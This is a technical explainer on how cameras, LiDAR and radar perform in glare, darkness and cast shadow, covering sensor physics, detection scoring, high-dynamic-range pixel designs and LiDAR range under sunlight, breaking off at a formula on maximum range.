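# Cameras and LiDAR in bad light: why driving systems use laser point clouds against shadow, glare and darkness

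## How cameras, LiDAR and radar measure a road scene

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that sends out laser light and computes distance from the light that returns. Most companies that build self-driving cars use it alongside cameras and radar, which works similarly but with radio waves. Tesla, the best-known exception, relies on cameras. Much of the debate over the two approaches concerns bad light. A camera depends on light from the scene, so deep shadow, a low sun or an unlit road can spoil its image, while a LiDAR supplies its own light. Judging whether this makes LiDAR necessary requires knowing what each sensor records.

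For example, a pedestrian may be walking in the shade of a bridge 100 metres ahead of a car, with a low sun shining towards the car from behind the bridge. The camera records a very bright patch of sky above a dark region, in which the pedestrian is only slightly lighter or darker than the wall behind. If the exposure suits the sky, the pedestrian is nearly black, and if it suits the shade, the sky pixels saturate, meaning that more light no longer changes their reading. The LiDAR records a few points in an upright cluster at 100 metres, with the points from the wall some way behind them. The radar records an echo at about the same distance, the speed at which the pedestrian approaches or recedes, and only a rough direction.

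Cameras are passive sensors that record light already in the scene. LiDAR and radar are active sensors that send out a signal and measure what comes back.

Each camera pixel records the brightness of light from one direction, usually in three colour bands between about 400 and 700 nanometres, but not how far away the object is. A 1.8-metre adult at 100 metres looks as tall in the image as a 0.9-metre toddler at 50 metres, so software has to infer which it is from body shape, where the feet meet the road, or patterns learned in training. A second camera helps because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one, but the shift shrinks quickly with distance. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object at 100 metres shifts by 6 pixels, and a one-pixel error in matching the images puts it at 86 or 120 metres. Matching also needs visible contrast,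 which bad light reduces.

A pulsed LiDAR gets distance from a clock. It fires a short laser pulse, waits for the reflection, and multiplies half the speed of light by the travel time:

r = c × Δt / 2

The formula divides by two because the light travels to the target and back. If a pulse returns after 667 nanoseconds, the target is 300,000,000 × 0.000000667 / 2, or about 100 metres, away. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres at any range. Some newer LiDARs instead send a continuous beam of changing frequency, which also measures the target's speed directly. However, *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020), a review by two engineers at Renault, found that pulsed designs were the most common on the market.

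The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions by rotating, by tilting a small mirror, or by lighting the whole scene at once and timing the return on an array of detectors. This produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions, usually with the intensity (brightness) of each return. Point clouds get sparser with distance. Geo Week News' *DARPA Urban Challenge*, a report on a 2007 robot race, describes an influential early Velodyne scanner with 64 lasers, a million points a second, and a vertical field of view of 26 degrees. At ten rotations a second and with evenly spaced beams, each rotation would put roughly three points on a pedestrian at 100 metres and about 75 at 20 metres. Current sensors produce much denser point clouds, but the number of points on an object still falls with the square of its distance.

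The strength of each LiDAR return falls with distance. In Li and Ibanez-Guzman's formula, the received power rises with the energy of the pulse and the reflectance of the surface, and falls with the square of the range, so a coat at 200 metres returns a hundredth of the power it returns at 20. Eye-safety limits restrict how much manufacturers can raise the laser's power to compensate. Most use near-infrared light between 850 and 950 nanometres, often 905, which cheap silicon detectors can pick up. The alternative is 1,550 nanometres, where the safety standard permits more power, but the detectors cost more and water in the air absorbs more of the light.

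Most automotive radar operates near 77 gigahertz, at a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres, some four thousand times that of a 905-nanometre laser. Because a narrow beam requires an antenna many wavelengths wide, radar needs a much larger antenna than a laser needs aperture to produce the same beam width. A radar antenna 10 centimetres across produces a beam of about 2 degrees, which is nearly 4 metres wide at 100 metres and can easily cover both a pedestrian and a parked car. But radar can measure relative speed from the Doppler shift, the change in the echo's frequency caused by the target's motion. At 77 gigahertz, a person walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 770 hertz.

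None of the three sensors can fully replace the others. A point cloud contains no colour, so it can't show whether a traffic light is red or green. Li and Ibanez-Guzman rate LiDAR as reliable on position and shape but weaker than cameras at recognising what an object is. U.S. DOT's *Select the Right Combination of Sensors to Match Application Needs* (2026) likewise concludes that no single technology combines accurate geometry, an understanding of the scene and robustness to weather. No serious proposal uses LiDAR instead of cameras, and the current dispute is about whether cameras need LiDAR as well.

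### Darkness, glare, cast shadow and particles

Illuminance, the amount of visible light falling on a surface, varies enormously on ordinary roads. The figures below are rough.

| Situation | Illuminance (lux) |
| --- | --- |
| Moonless night, no lamps | 0.001 |
| Full moon | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Lit street at night | 5 to 20 |
| Under a bridge by day | several hundred to a few thousand |
| Open shade on a clear day | 10,000 |
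| Noon sun | 100,000 |

When the whole scene is dark, a camera collects few photons, so random noise makes up more of the picture. A LiDAR works slightly better in the dark than in daylight, because no sunlight enters its receiver along with the returning pulse. Some of the light a camera records at night comes from the car's own headlamps. Headlamp and camera together therefore work somewhat like an active sensor, but they don't time the light's return, and this holds only as far as the beam reaches.

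Glare is a loss of contrast that occurs when light from a strong source scatters in the optics or saturates the sensor. It has little to do with the overall light level, and both oncoming high beams on a dark road and the late-afternoon sun cause it.

A cast shadow is an area that receives less light because an object blocks the source. It is often still well lit. Even 1,000 lux under a bridge is about a hundred times what a street lamp provides. Shadows are difficult for cameras because the surroundings are much brighter and because the shadow's edge can look like the edge of a real object.

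Unlike darkness, airborne particles such as fog, rain, snow, dust and spray from lorries affect LiDAR as well as cameras, because they scatter light from any source. A laser pulse has to pass through them twice, on the way to the object and on the way back, and Li and Ibanez-Guzman include a separate factor for this loss in their power formula.

Writers often confuse bad light with bad weather. Encyclopedia.pub lists glare among "harsh weather conditions", next to snow and fog. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) says that LiDAR can measure distance at night, then claims that it performs very accurately in heavy rain, snow and fog, as though the first point supported the second. Michigan Tech's *Benchmarking Sensors for Vehicle Computer Vision Systems*, an older project page, rates sensors separately for robustness to day and night and to weather. LiDAR gets "high" for day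 and night but only "medium" for weather, radar gets "high" on both, and the camera gets "low" on both. Separating the two is correct, although these are summary ratings and not measurements.

Single cases can mislead in the same way. According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, showed an audience a dust storm in Phoenix where the camera image was almost empty but the LiDAR detected a pedestrian at the roadside. This is good evidence that LiDAR can work in some dust, but it isn't evidence about darkness or shadow and doesn't settle how LiDAR performs in thicker dust or fog.

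Engineers often use "shadow" for the empty region of a point cloud behind an object that blocks the laser. This report calls that region an occlusion gap to avoid confusion with shadows cast by the sun. Suppose a LiDAR sits 2 metres above the road and the far edge of a car's roof, 1.5 metres high, is 20 metres away. The lowest beam that clears the roof reaches the ground at 80 metres, so there are no road points for 60 metres behind the car. The gap moves with the sensor and is just as large at midnight as in sunlight. Inside a cast shadow, the LiDAR still measures the road surface normally. A camera in the same position as the LiDAR has the same blind region, but its image shows no hole because the pixels of the blocking car fill it.

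### What a detection network produces, and its scores

A detector, usually a neural network trained on scenes in which people have labelled the road users, turns raw pixels and points into a list of objects. For 3D object detection, each entry has a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a position, a length, width and height, a heading, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Some networks add a velocity. Planning software works from this list, so bad light matters to the extent that it causes errors in the list, which a degraded image does not always do.

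To score a detection, an evaluator first decides whether it matches a real object. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, or by their combined volume in 3D. For example, a car seen from above might be 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box might be the right size but 1 metre too far forward. The overlap is then 3 × 2 = 6 square metres, the combined area is 8 + 8 − 6 = 10, and the IoU is 0.6. KITTI, a long-running public benchmark, requires 0.7 for cars, so the car would count as missed and the box as a false alarm.

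Distance errors lower the score more for small objects. A pedestrian box 60 centimetres square that is off by 30 centimetres has an IoU of only 0.33, below KITTI's threshold of 0.5 for pedestrians. A camera-based detector can therefore find a person in the image but get no credit because its distance estimate is slightly off. Part of the gap between camera and LiDAR scores comes from distance errors that also occur at noon, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of bad light alone. The nuScenes benchmark is more lenient and accepts a match when the centres of the predicted and true boxes are within a set distance, up to 4 metres at its loosest setting.

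Mean average precision (mAP) combines missed objects and false alarms into one score. Suppose a test contains four pedestrians and a detector makes five reports. Sorted from most to least confident, the reports are correct, correct, false, correct and false. Precision is the share of reports so far that are correct, so it is 1, 1 and 3/4 when the detector finds the first, second and third pedestrians. The detector misses the fourth, which counts as 0. The average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, though benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision values before averaging them. mAP is the mean of the average precisions for each class. If the same detector has an average precision of 0.85 for cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.77.

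A single mAP score also averages over all the scenes in the test. If nine in ten frames come from daytime, failing badly at night may only slightly lower a detector's mAP.

### The claim that LiDAR is indispensable

One argument for LiDAR is that automated driving cannot do without it because it does not depend on ambient light. In *Safety to the power of three*, a press release for the CES trade show in January 2020, Bosch calls LiDAR "indispensable for driving functions at SAE Levels 3 to 5", the levels at which the system rather than a person watches the road. One of its reasons is that harsh light can always dazzle a camera. Waymo (2021) wrote that its point clouds reach 300 metres in all lighting conditions, enough to spot a pedestrian a city block away on a moonless night, and Waymo (2026) wrote that LiDAR "lights up its own way". Among research papers, *Cyclops* (Gao, Shu and colleagues,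 2026) describes LiDAR's geometry and intensity as illumination-invariant, whereas *TriLICT* (2026) uses the weaker phrase "more robust to illumination changes".

The argument for LiDAR combines the claim that ambient light has little effect on what a LiDAR measures with the claim that a driving system without LiDAR cannot be safe enough in bad light. The first could be true and the second false if better cameras, headlamps and radar cover the same situations. Waymo itself says that its newest cameras can capture detail in deep shadow while high beams shine straight into them. Electrek reports that Dolgov concedes people drive with just their eyes, but argues that cameras stop improving short of a strongly superhuman standard, which is a claim about rare failures over very many miles. Companies' development decisions don't settle whether LiDAR is necessary either. Grudzinska (2023), in *Lidar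 technology*, reported for the broadcaster DW that Bosch, ZF and Continental had suspended LiDAR development, while maintaining that autonomous driving would need it in the future.

LiDAR earned its reputation in a series of races for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In 2004 fifteen vehicles set off across the Mojave desert, and none covered more than 5% of the 142-mile course. Stanford's car Stanley won the next race, in 2005, carrying five laser scanners, a colour camera and two radars (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006). But the lasers measured the terrain only to about 25 metres, which a car at 40 miles per hour covers in 1.4 seconds. *Toward Robotic Cars*, a later review of the races, describes how the software extended this range. The lasers identified safe ground just ahead, and ten times a second the software used that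 patch to learn what drivable ground looked like in the camera image, which extended the view to as much as 200 metres. Velodyne, then a maker of loudspeakers, turned to LiDAR after the 2004 race. Its president told Geo Week News that the company had become unhappy with stereo cameras and "went into LIDAR". By his count, seven of the eleven finalists used its $75,000 scanner in the 2007 race, which ran through a mock city with traffic. Business Wire's *Velodyne Lidar Tops Winning Urban Challenge Vehicles* (2007) put it on five of the six cars that finished. Both the 2005 and 2007 finals took place in daylight, so LiDAR proved itself there by measuring shape and distance, and the races offer almost no evidence on how it compares with a camera in the dark.

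## What glare, darkness and shadow do to a camera image

Light from a road scene passes through the windscreen and the lens, releases electrons in a pixel, and becomes a number that software turns into an image. Each step can lose information. Dirt, scratches and smears on the windscreen scatter light, and the lens surfaces scatter and reflect more. A pixel can hold a limited number of electrons, and the circuit that reads them adds a small random error. Automatic exposure control sets how long the pixels collect light, usually from the brightness of earlier frames, so the setting lags behind sudden changes in light. An image signal processor, the chip or software that produces a normal-looking picture, then compresses a wide range of sensor values into the 256 levels of an 8-bit image. A detection network can avoid this last loss by using the sensor values directly, but it can't recover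 light that a full pixel never recorded.

### Dynamic range

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest signals a sensor can record at once. Engineers calculate it from the full-well capacity, which is the number of electrons a pixel holds before it saturates, and the read noise, which is the random error of the readout circuit, also in electrons:

dynamic range (dB) = 20 × log10 (full-well capacity / read noise)

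A pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 2 electrons can record a ratio of 5,000 between its strongest and weakest signals, or about 74 dB. Each further factor of ten in that ratio adds 20 dB. Conventional sensors cover 65 to 75 dB in a single exposure, according to *Advancements in Active-Pixel-Type CMOS Image Sensor Design Techniques and Architectures* (Sim and Jun, 2026), so this pixel is near the top of the ordinary range.

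A road with a low sun has far more contrast. A few degrees above the horizon, the sun has a luminance (its brightness as seen from the camera) of very roughly 100 million candelas per square metre. A dark coat that reflects 5% of the 1,000 lux under a bridge has a luminance of about 16. The ratio is about 6 million, or 136 dB, which is more than a thousand times what the pixel covers. Published figures are similar. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* gives 120 dB for a typical outdoor scene and describes a tunnel exit with the sun in view as harder still. *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well* puts the background of an automotive scene at over 130 dB.

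A driving system doesn't need to measure the sun's disc, so a fairer test of an ordinary sensor is a white van in full sun, reflecting 80% of 100,000 lux, in the same picture as the coat. The van is 1,600 times as bright as the coat, a difference of 64 dB, which is within the pixel's nominal 74 dB range. But if the exposure is just short enough to avoid saturating the van, light from the coat releases about 6 electrons per pixel. The random arrival of photons and the read noise together cause an error of about 3 electrons, so the signal-to-noise ratio is only 2. The lower limit of dynamic range is a signal equal to the read noise, but recognising a person takes a much stronger signal.

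### Glare

Glare saturates the pixels near a light source and scatters light across the rest of the image, which lowers contrast. Saturated pixels all have the same maximum value, whether they show a brake lamp, a patch of sky or a white van. A shorter exposure reduces saturation but darkens the rest of the picture.

No exposure setting removes the veil, because a shorter exposure reduces the scattered light and the wanted light by the same factor. Suppose light from a coat releases 100 electrons per pixel and light from the wall behind it releases 200, making the wall twice as bright. If the veil adds 1,000 electrons to each, the totals are 1,100 and 1,200, and the wall is only 9% brighter. Halving the exposure gives 550 and 600, which is still a 9% difference. Software can estimate the veil and subtract it, but the veil's photons arrive at random, and subtraction doesn't remove the noise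 this adds. On the wall, the noise rises from about 14 electrons to 35, so the difference between coat and wall drops from seven times the noise to less than three times.

*Broadband nonlinear modulation of incoherent light using a transparent optoelectronic neuron array* measured the effect of glare with a phone camera and a striped pattern. Beside a bright source, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 14.2 to 1.08. With the phone's automatic exposure on, the ratio was slightly lower, at 0.86.

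At night, even a small amount of stray light inside the lens can affect the image. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2025) note in *ISETHDR*, a simulation of driving scenes partly funded by Ford, that a modern lens coating reflects less than 1% of the light. Stray light has to reflect at least twice to reach the sensor, so any one pair of surfaces usually contributes less than a ten-thousandth of the source's light. However, a headlamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark regions next to it. A reflection with a ten-thousandth of the headlamp's brightness would be ten times as bright as the dark region it covers, and a lens has many pairs of surfaces.

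Liu and colleagues also photographed a cyclist in front of headlights at night, at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. Longer exposures at first made the cyclist easier to see, but at 40 milliseconds the flare from the headlights had spread and hid much of the cyclist. Lengthening the exposure, the usual way to compensate for darkness, therefore makes glare worse when the same picture contains both.

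A sensor's data sheet is therefore a poor guide to the dynamic range of the camera built around it. *Camera Dynamic Range Measurement* (Plutino, Bagnati and Rizzi, 2024) found that a camera's real range depends on the lens and on where the bright and dark areas lie in the scene. *Making Dynamic Range Measurements Robust Against Flare Light*, from the camera-testing software maker Imatest, identifies stray light as the main reason that cameras have less dynamic range than their sensors, the best of which reach 150 dB.

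### Tunnel exits and low sun

At a tunnel exit, the light can change faster than a camera can adjust its exposure. Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues (2026), in *Bracketing Shows the Way*, drove a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car out of a tunnel, from 30 lux inside to 80,000 lux outside. With ordinary automatic exposure, almost the whole image saturated at the exit. For about a second, software could match almost no features between frames, and it needs those matches to estimate the car's motion. Over stretches of 5 metres, two established programs had typical errors of 9.8 and 11 metres, and a third lost track in every run. Entering the tunnel did not cause this failure, because the light changed more gradually.

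The gap would probably be much shorter on a real car. The team slowed the cameras to 4 frames per second so that the model, at 4.3 metres per second, moved as far between frames as a road car at 32 metres per second with a 30-frame-per-second camera. The one-second gap therefore lasted about four frames. If a road car's exposure control also needs four frames to recover, the gap would last 0.13 seconds, or about 4 metres of travel. The team also used industrial cameras instead of high-dynamic-range automotive ones, and deliberately left out the motion sensors that would normally bridge a short gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for how long a production car would be affected, though it is good evidence for the mechanism.

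Public measurements of production cameras facing a low sun are scarce. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, lists sun glare and headlight glare among its 2026 test conditions, but *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, 2026) tested only conditions suited to a test track, which included night but not sun glare. According to *PaniCar* (2025), earlier research on lens flare mostly scored the quality of still pictures from ordinary cameras rather than detection in video from driver-assistance cameras. The industry standard for measuring dynamic range, flare and noise in these cameras only came out in March 2025, according to *IEEE-2020 Standard Testing* by the test laboratory Image Engineering.

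### Darkness

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should collect N of them typically collects about √N more or fewer. This variation is called shot noise, and no sensor can avoid it. If N counts the photons that release an electron and R is the read noise, then, leaving out some smaller terms:

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + R²)

Liu and colleagues estimate that, in large parts of a night scene, a typical pixel captures only a few dozen photons per exposure. With 36 photons, even a perfect sensor with no read noise has a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.

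That is close to where recognition starts to fail. In *Quantifying the Impact of Headlamp Light Distribution on Automotive Camera Perception*, Hoffmann, Lerch and colleagues (2026) trained six neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other objects cropped from street photographs, then added increasing noise to the images. Performance held up fairly well until the signal-to-noise ratio approached 5, then dropped steeply. The noise was artificial and simpler than a real sensor's, so the threshold is approximate, but earlier studies also put it between 5 and 10.

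On an unlit road, the camera depends on how far the headlamps reach. Hoffmann and colleagues took this distance from measurements of 16 production systems. Low beams lit the road to at least 3 lux for 85 to 168 metres, depending on the system, and high beams for 163 to 347 metres. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a one-second reaction time needs about 83 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 129 metres from 130 km/h. The weakest low beam only just covers the stopping distance from 100 km/h.

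An illuminance of 3 lux gives a camera little light. A coat that reflects 10% of it has a luminance of about 0.1 candelas per square metre. The study's baseline camera has pixels 2.5 micrometres wide, an f/2.8 lens and an exposure of 20 milliseconds. By a rough calculation, about ten photons from the coat reach each pixel, and the colour filter absorbs two-thirds of them. The remaining light produces about 3 electrons and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5.

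The study then simulated how much of the safety-relevant area ahead of the car had a good enough signal. The share ranged from 19% with the weakest headlamps to 53% with the strongest. The camera wouldn't necessarily miss pedestrians in the rest of the area, because the simulation includes only light from the headlamps and, in the most urgent areas, requires 99.9% of the networks' best performance. The large difference between headlamps is more informative than either percentage, and it suggests that poor lighting causes some of what looks like a camera problem.

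A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves across the image. A car turning at 20 degrees per second rotates by 0.4 degrees in 20 milliseconds. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, this smears the whole picture by 14 pixels, more than the width of a pedestrian at 100 metres. Halving the exposure halves the blur, but the coat in the example then yields only 1.5 electrons per pixel, with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1. Raising the gain helps much less, because it amplifies the signal and its shot noise alike. Larger pixels and wider lenses help, as does removing the colour filters. In Hoffmann and colleagues' simulation, removing them raised the average share from 38% to 56%, though such a camera can't tell a red light from a green one by colour.

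In track tests by Perez and colleagues, a current production camera detected the target car less often at night and measured its distance and speed less accurately, while the radar on the same test car was not significantly affected. The tests used one camera model and one radar. Thermal and gated cameras, which a later section covers, avoid much of this problem.

### Cast shadows

A cast shadow dims all the surfaces inside it by about the same factor, so their brightness ratios stay about the same but the differences between them shrink. In full sun at 100,000 lux, white lane paint that reflects 50% of the light is five times as bright as asphalt that reflects 10%. In open shade at 10,000 lux, the paint is still five times as bright, but the difference is a tenth as large and more easily lost in noise or rounding.

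The edge of the shadow is a separate problem. Sunlit asphalt is ten times as bright as shaded asphalt, so the contrast at the shadow's edge is stronger than at the edge of the paint. Sunlit asphalt is also twice as bright as shaded paint, so no single brightness threshold can separate paint from road across the whole picture. The shadow's edge is not always soft enough to distinguish it from a paint edge. Because the sun's disc is about half a degree wide, an object one metre from the road surface, measured along the sun's rays, casts a shadow with an edge only about a centimetre wide.

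The resulting errors depend on the task. In lane detection, the shadow of a guard rail can form a long straight edge that looks like a marking, while tree shadows break real markings into pieces. Software that labels each pixel as road or not road can mistake the shaded part of the road for a different surface and exclude it. Obstacle detection can mistake a dark patch for an object, causing the car to brake unnecessarily. Researchers have also used carefully shaped shadows alone to make image classifiers misread traffic signs.

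Shadows can also distort distance estimates. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon behind a 1.8-metre pedestrian, the shadow stretches about 10 metres towards the camera. If the predicted box includes the whole shadow, software that uses the bottom of the box as the point where the feet meet the road will estimate that a pedestrian 50 metres away is only about 40 metres away.

Modern networks learn to discount many ordinary shadows. The road texture usually continues across a shadow's edge, and shaded surfaces look slightly bluer because the sky lights them. These cues are weakest when the shaded area is nearly black, which is also when the shadow's edge is strongest. How often a system fails depends heavily on its training scenes.

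### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Most high-dynamic-range pixels take two or more readings at different sensitivities. A split pixel contains a large and a small light detector. In the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small detector is 100 times less sensitive, which can increase the dynamic range by up to 40 dB. The large detector recorded the inside of a tunnel, and the small one recorded the bright exit. Dual conversion gain reads the same electrons twice, with high amplification for dark areas and low amplification for bright ones. The ON Semiconductor sensor in *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) uses an extra capacitor to collect the electrons that overflow from a full pixel. The sensor in *Performance Characterization and Tuning of a Charge-Splitting High Dynamic Range 4-Tap CMOS*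 (Feng, Kagawa and colleagues, 2025) switches the electrons rapidly between four stores, each of which gets a different share of the exposure.

| Pixel design | Range in one exposure | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional (Sim and Jun) | 65 to 75 dB | Loses either the bright or the dark part of the scene |
| Dual conversion gain (Sim and Jun) | about 90 dB | Noise jumps where the two readings join |
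| Overflow capacitor (Oh and colleagues) | 97 dB | Heat adds noise where the readings join |
| Charge splitting (Feng and colleagues) | 126 dB | Prototype pixels are 16.8 micrometres wide |

Feng and colleagues write that automotive uses often require more than 120 dB in one exposure, so the best of these designs nominally reach the target. Performance in real glare can be lower. *Performance investigation of cameras using HDR sensors for daylight glare evaluations* reports indoor tests of two high-dynamic-range cameras. One had a much smaller usable range than specified. The other was accurate to within 10% in bright areas but noisy in darker ones under intense glare. One would expect this result if the sensor avoids saturation but the scattered light remains.

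It is also unclear how much these pixels help a detection network on average. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the split pixel made a motorcyclist visible in front of headlights, but detection scores across all the scenes barely changed. They argue that averages can hide the benefit in rare, important cases. This is plausible, but they support it with only two example scenes.

**Multiple exposures.** An ordinary sensor can take a long and a short exposure and combine them. Each factor of 10 between the exposure times adds 20 dB of dynamic range, so combining exposures of 16 and 0.16 milliseconds would extend the 74 dB pixel to 114 dB. But the exposures happen at different times, and Sim and Jun report that movement between them causes missing parts of objects, coloured edges and distorted shapes.

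A program can sometimes use the separate exposures without combining them into one picture. Gamache and colleagues cycled through three exposure levels and passed the separate images to their own motion-estimation program. At the tunnel exit, the program's error fell from 4.97 metres with ordinary automatic exposure to 1.10 metres. When they merged the same images first, the error was 2.91 metres. Their program is still too slow to run while driving.

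**LED flicker.** Many traffic lights and car lamps use LEDs that switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. An LED that flashes 100 times a second and is lit 10% of the time is on for 1 millisecond in every 10. A 0.13-millisecond exposure catches some of its light only about 11% of the time, so a red traffic light looks off in most exposures that short. An exposure longer than the full cycle always catches a flash, but in daylight it tends to saturate an ordinary pixel. The overflow capacitor makes Oh and colleagues' sensor slower to saturate, so it can use a long exposure of 16.6 milliseconds. For the brightest scenes, the sensor adds a second exposure of 0.13 milliseconds, which extends its dynamic range to 120 dB. It still detects very bright LEDs, but their recorded brightness varies widely from frame to frame.

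**Coatings, hoods and glare-removal software.** An uncoated glass surface reflects about 4% of the light, so a coating that reduces this to 1% cuts a double reflection by a factor of 16. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), on cameras for spacecraft, lists coatings, hoods and the shape of the lens barrel as the usual defences. A hood blocks light from outside the field of view, so it doesn't help with a low sun straight ahead. Lens coatings can't stop dirt on the windscreen from scattering light. Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, trained a network to remove veiling glare and lens blur together. Such software can restore contrast, but shot noise from the glare limits how much real detail it can recover.

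**Learned exposure.** A network can set the exposure to help the detector instead of to reach a fixed average brightness. *JOCA* (2025) simulated abrupt switches between night and day. When the scene became bright, control based on the previous frame's brightness often saturated the image, while learned control avoided this by using moderate settings. Results in the field are less clear. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the same laboratory as the tunnel experiment, found that ordinary automatic exposure remained a strong choice for estimating a vehicle's motion. Even a well-chosen exposure can't extend the sensor's range, so if a scene has too much contrast, part of the image will still saturate or go dark.

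**Raw sensor values.** Raw values are the sensor's output before the image signal processor changes it, and they rise in proportion to the light. *Dark-ISP* (2025) argues that the usual conversion to 8 bits loses substantial information in low light. In the earlier example, if the van's brightness is 1, the coat's is about 0.0006, and a wall twice as bright as the coat is about 0.0013. Stored in proportion in 8 bits, the coat and the wall both round to zero. The standard brightness curve for computer images lifts them only to 2 and 4 out of 255, although stronger processing for high-contrast scenes can lift them further. Tesla's "direct photon-counting", a claim examined in a later section, appears to be a version of the same idea of using raw values.

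Feeding raw values to a network also causes problems. *ILLRAW* (2026) shows that these values crowd into a narrow part of the scale, especially in low light, and notes that conventional processing improves detection by spreading them out. Most recent methods therefore train a small processing stage along with the detector. One of these, *Dark-ISP*, reports better detection than earlier methods on three sets of low-light raw images. *RAWild* (2026) includes driving scenes recorded in 24 bits and reports fewer missed objects in dark regions, though its evidence for this is a selection of example pictures. *SimROD* (2025) identifies the small number of raw training images as a main problem, along with sensor noise, which now reaches the network unfiltered.

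## Why shadows and sunlight barely change a LiDAR point cloud

For a LiDAR, any light other than its own laser is noise. In bright sun, this noise reduces the maximum distance at which the LiDAR can detect a dark object. At shorter distances, the returning pulse is so much stronger than the noise that the point cloud hardly changes between noon, shade and midnight. The difference in strength depends on how much laser light and how much sunlight the target reflects into the receiver.

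### The laser echo and the solar background

Suppose a laser pulse hits a matt surface that faces the sensor. The surface reflects a fraction ρ of the light, its reflectivity, and scatters it in all directions in front of it. For an ideal matt surface, the power it sends straight back per unit of solid angle is the reflected power divided by π. A receiver lens of area A at distance R covers a solid angle of A / R², so the power of the echo is:

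P_echo = P_t × ρ × A × η × T² / (π × R²)

Here P_t is the peak power of the pulse, η is the share of light that gets through the receiver's optics, and T is the share that is left after one trip through the air. The echo's power falls with the square of the distance because the scattered light spreads out on its way back. The outgoing beam is narrow enough that nearly all of it lands on the target.

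The sun lights the same surface, and some of that light enters the receiver too. This is the solar background:

P_sun = E × cos θ × ρ × A × η × T × (a / f)²

E is the power of the sunlight per square metre at the wavelengths that the receiver's filter lets through. The angle θ is between the sun's rays and a line perpendicular to the surface, a is the radius of the detector, and f is the focal length of the lens. The ratio a / f sets how wide an area the detector sees.

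As long as the target fills the detector's field of view, the solar background does not depend on distance, apart from a small loss in the air. When the distance doubles, the lens receives a quarter as much light from each square centimetre of the surface, but the detector's field of view covers four times as many square centimetres. A sunlit wall looks equally bright from 10 metres and from 50 for the same reason.

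Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives a set of values for a pulsed LiDAR at 905 nanometres:

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Peak laser power | 45 W |
| Reflectivity of the target | 10% |
| Lens area (radius 25 mm) | 0.00196 m² |
| Share of light surviving one trip through the air | 98% |
| Efficiency of the optics | 72% for the laser, 80% for sunlight |
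| Illuminance | 100,000 lux |
| Sunlight within the filter's band | 29.4 W/m² |
| Angle of the sun | 60° |
| Detector radius and focal length | 0.1 mm and 30 mm |

With these values, a target at 100 metres returns about 195 nanowatts of laser light, roughly one part in 230 million of what the laser sent out. The solar background is about 25 nanowatts. At 200 metres the echo drops to 49 nanowatts, while the background stays at about 25 nanowatts.

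The detector in this example covers a circle 67 centimetres across at 100 metres, which is wider than most pedestrians, so some of the background light comes from whatever is behind them. If a sunlit white wall reflecting 80% of the light fills half of the circle, the background light rises from 25 to about 113 nanowatts. A pedestrian in a dark coat is therefore slightly harder for a LiDAR to detect in front of a bright wall than in front of a dark hedge, though the effect is much weaker than for a camera.

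### Noise, thresholds and false returns

As with glare in a camera, the electronics can subtract the steady part of the background but not its shot noise, the random variation in the number of photons. In Guo's example, about 690 photons of sunlight reach the detector during a 6-nanosecond pulse, and this number typically varies by about 26 either way, or about 1 nanowatt. The detector also misses some photons and amplifies the others unevenly, which by Guo's formulas raises the fluctuation to about 3 nanowatts. The echo from 100 metres is about 60 times as strong as this fluctuation.

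Most pulsed LiDARs detect an echo by comparing the detector's signal with a threshold. The circuit records when the signal crosses the threshold and converts that time to a distance. The LiDAR misses faint echoes if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, noise alone will sometimes cross it and produce a false return, a point in empty air at a random distance.

Guo sets the threshold at five times the random fluctuation. Noise alone exceeds this in fewer than 3 of every 10 million comparisons. After each pulse, the receiver checks for an echo for 4 microseconds, long enough for one to return from 600 metres, and makes about 400 comparisons. About one pulse in 8,700 therefore produces a false return. Lowering the threshold to four times the fluctuation would extend the maximum range by 12%, but about one pulse in 80 would produce a false return.

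The weakest echo the receiver can detect is five times 3.1 nanowatts, or about 16 nanowatts. The receiver detects an echo this weak only half the time, because noise lowers the peak as often as it raises it. The 195-nanowatt echo from the 10% target at 100 metres is about 12.5 times this threshold. Echo power falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range for this target is about 3.5 × 100, or 350 metres. This figure is optimistic because it leaves out electrical noise from the amplifier, for which Guo gives no value. If the electrical noise is as strong as the noise from sunlight, the maximum range is about 300 metres.

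### The fourth-root law

Sunlight has a surprisingly small effect on the maximum range because the range depends on two square roots. The random fluctuation rises with the square root of the solar background, and so does the weakest detectable echo. Because the echo falls with the square of the distance, the maximum range then changes only with the square root of the weakest detectable echo. Where sunlight is the main source of noise, this gives:

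R_max ∝ E^(−1/4)

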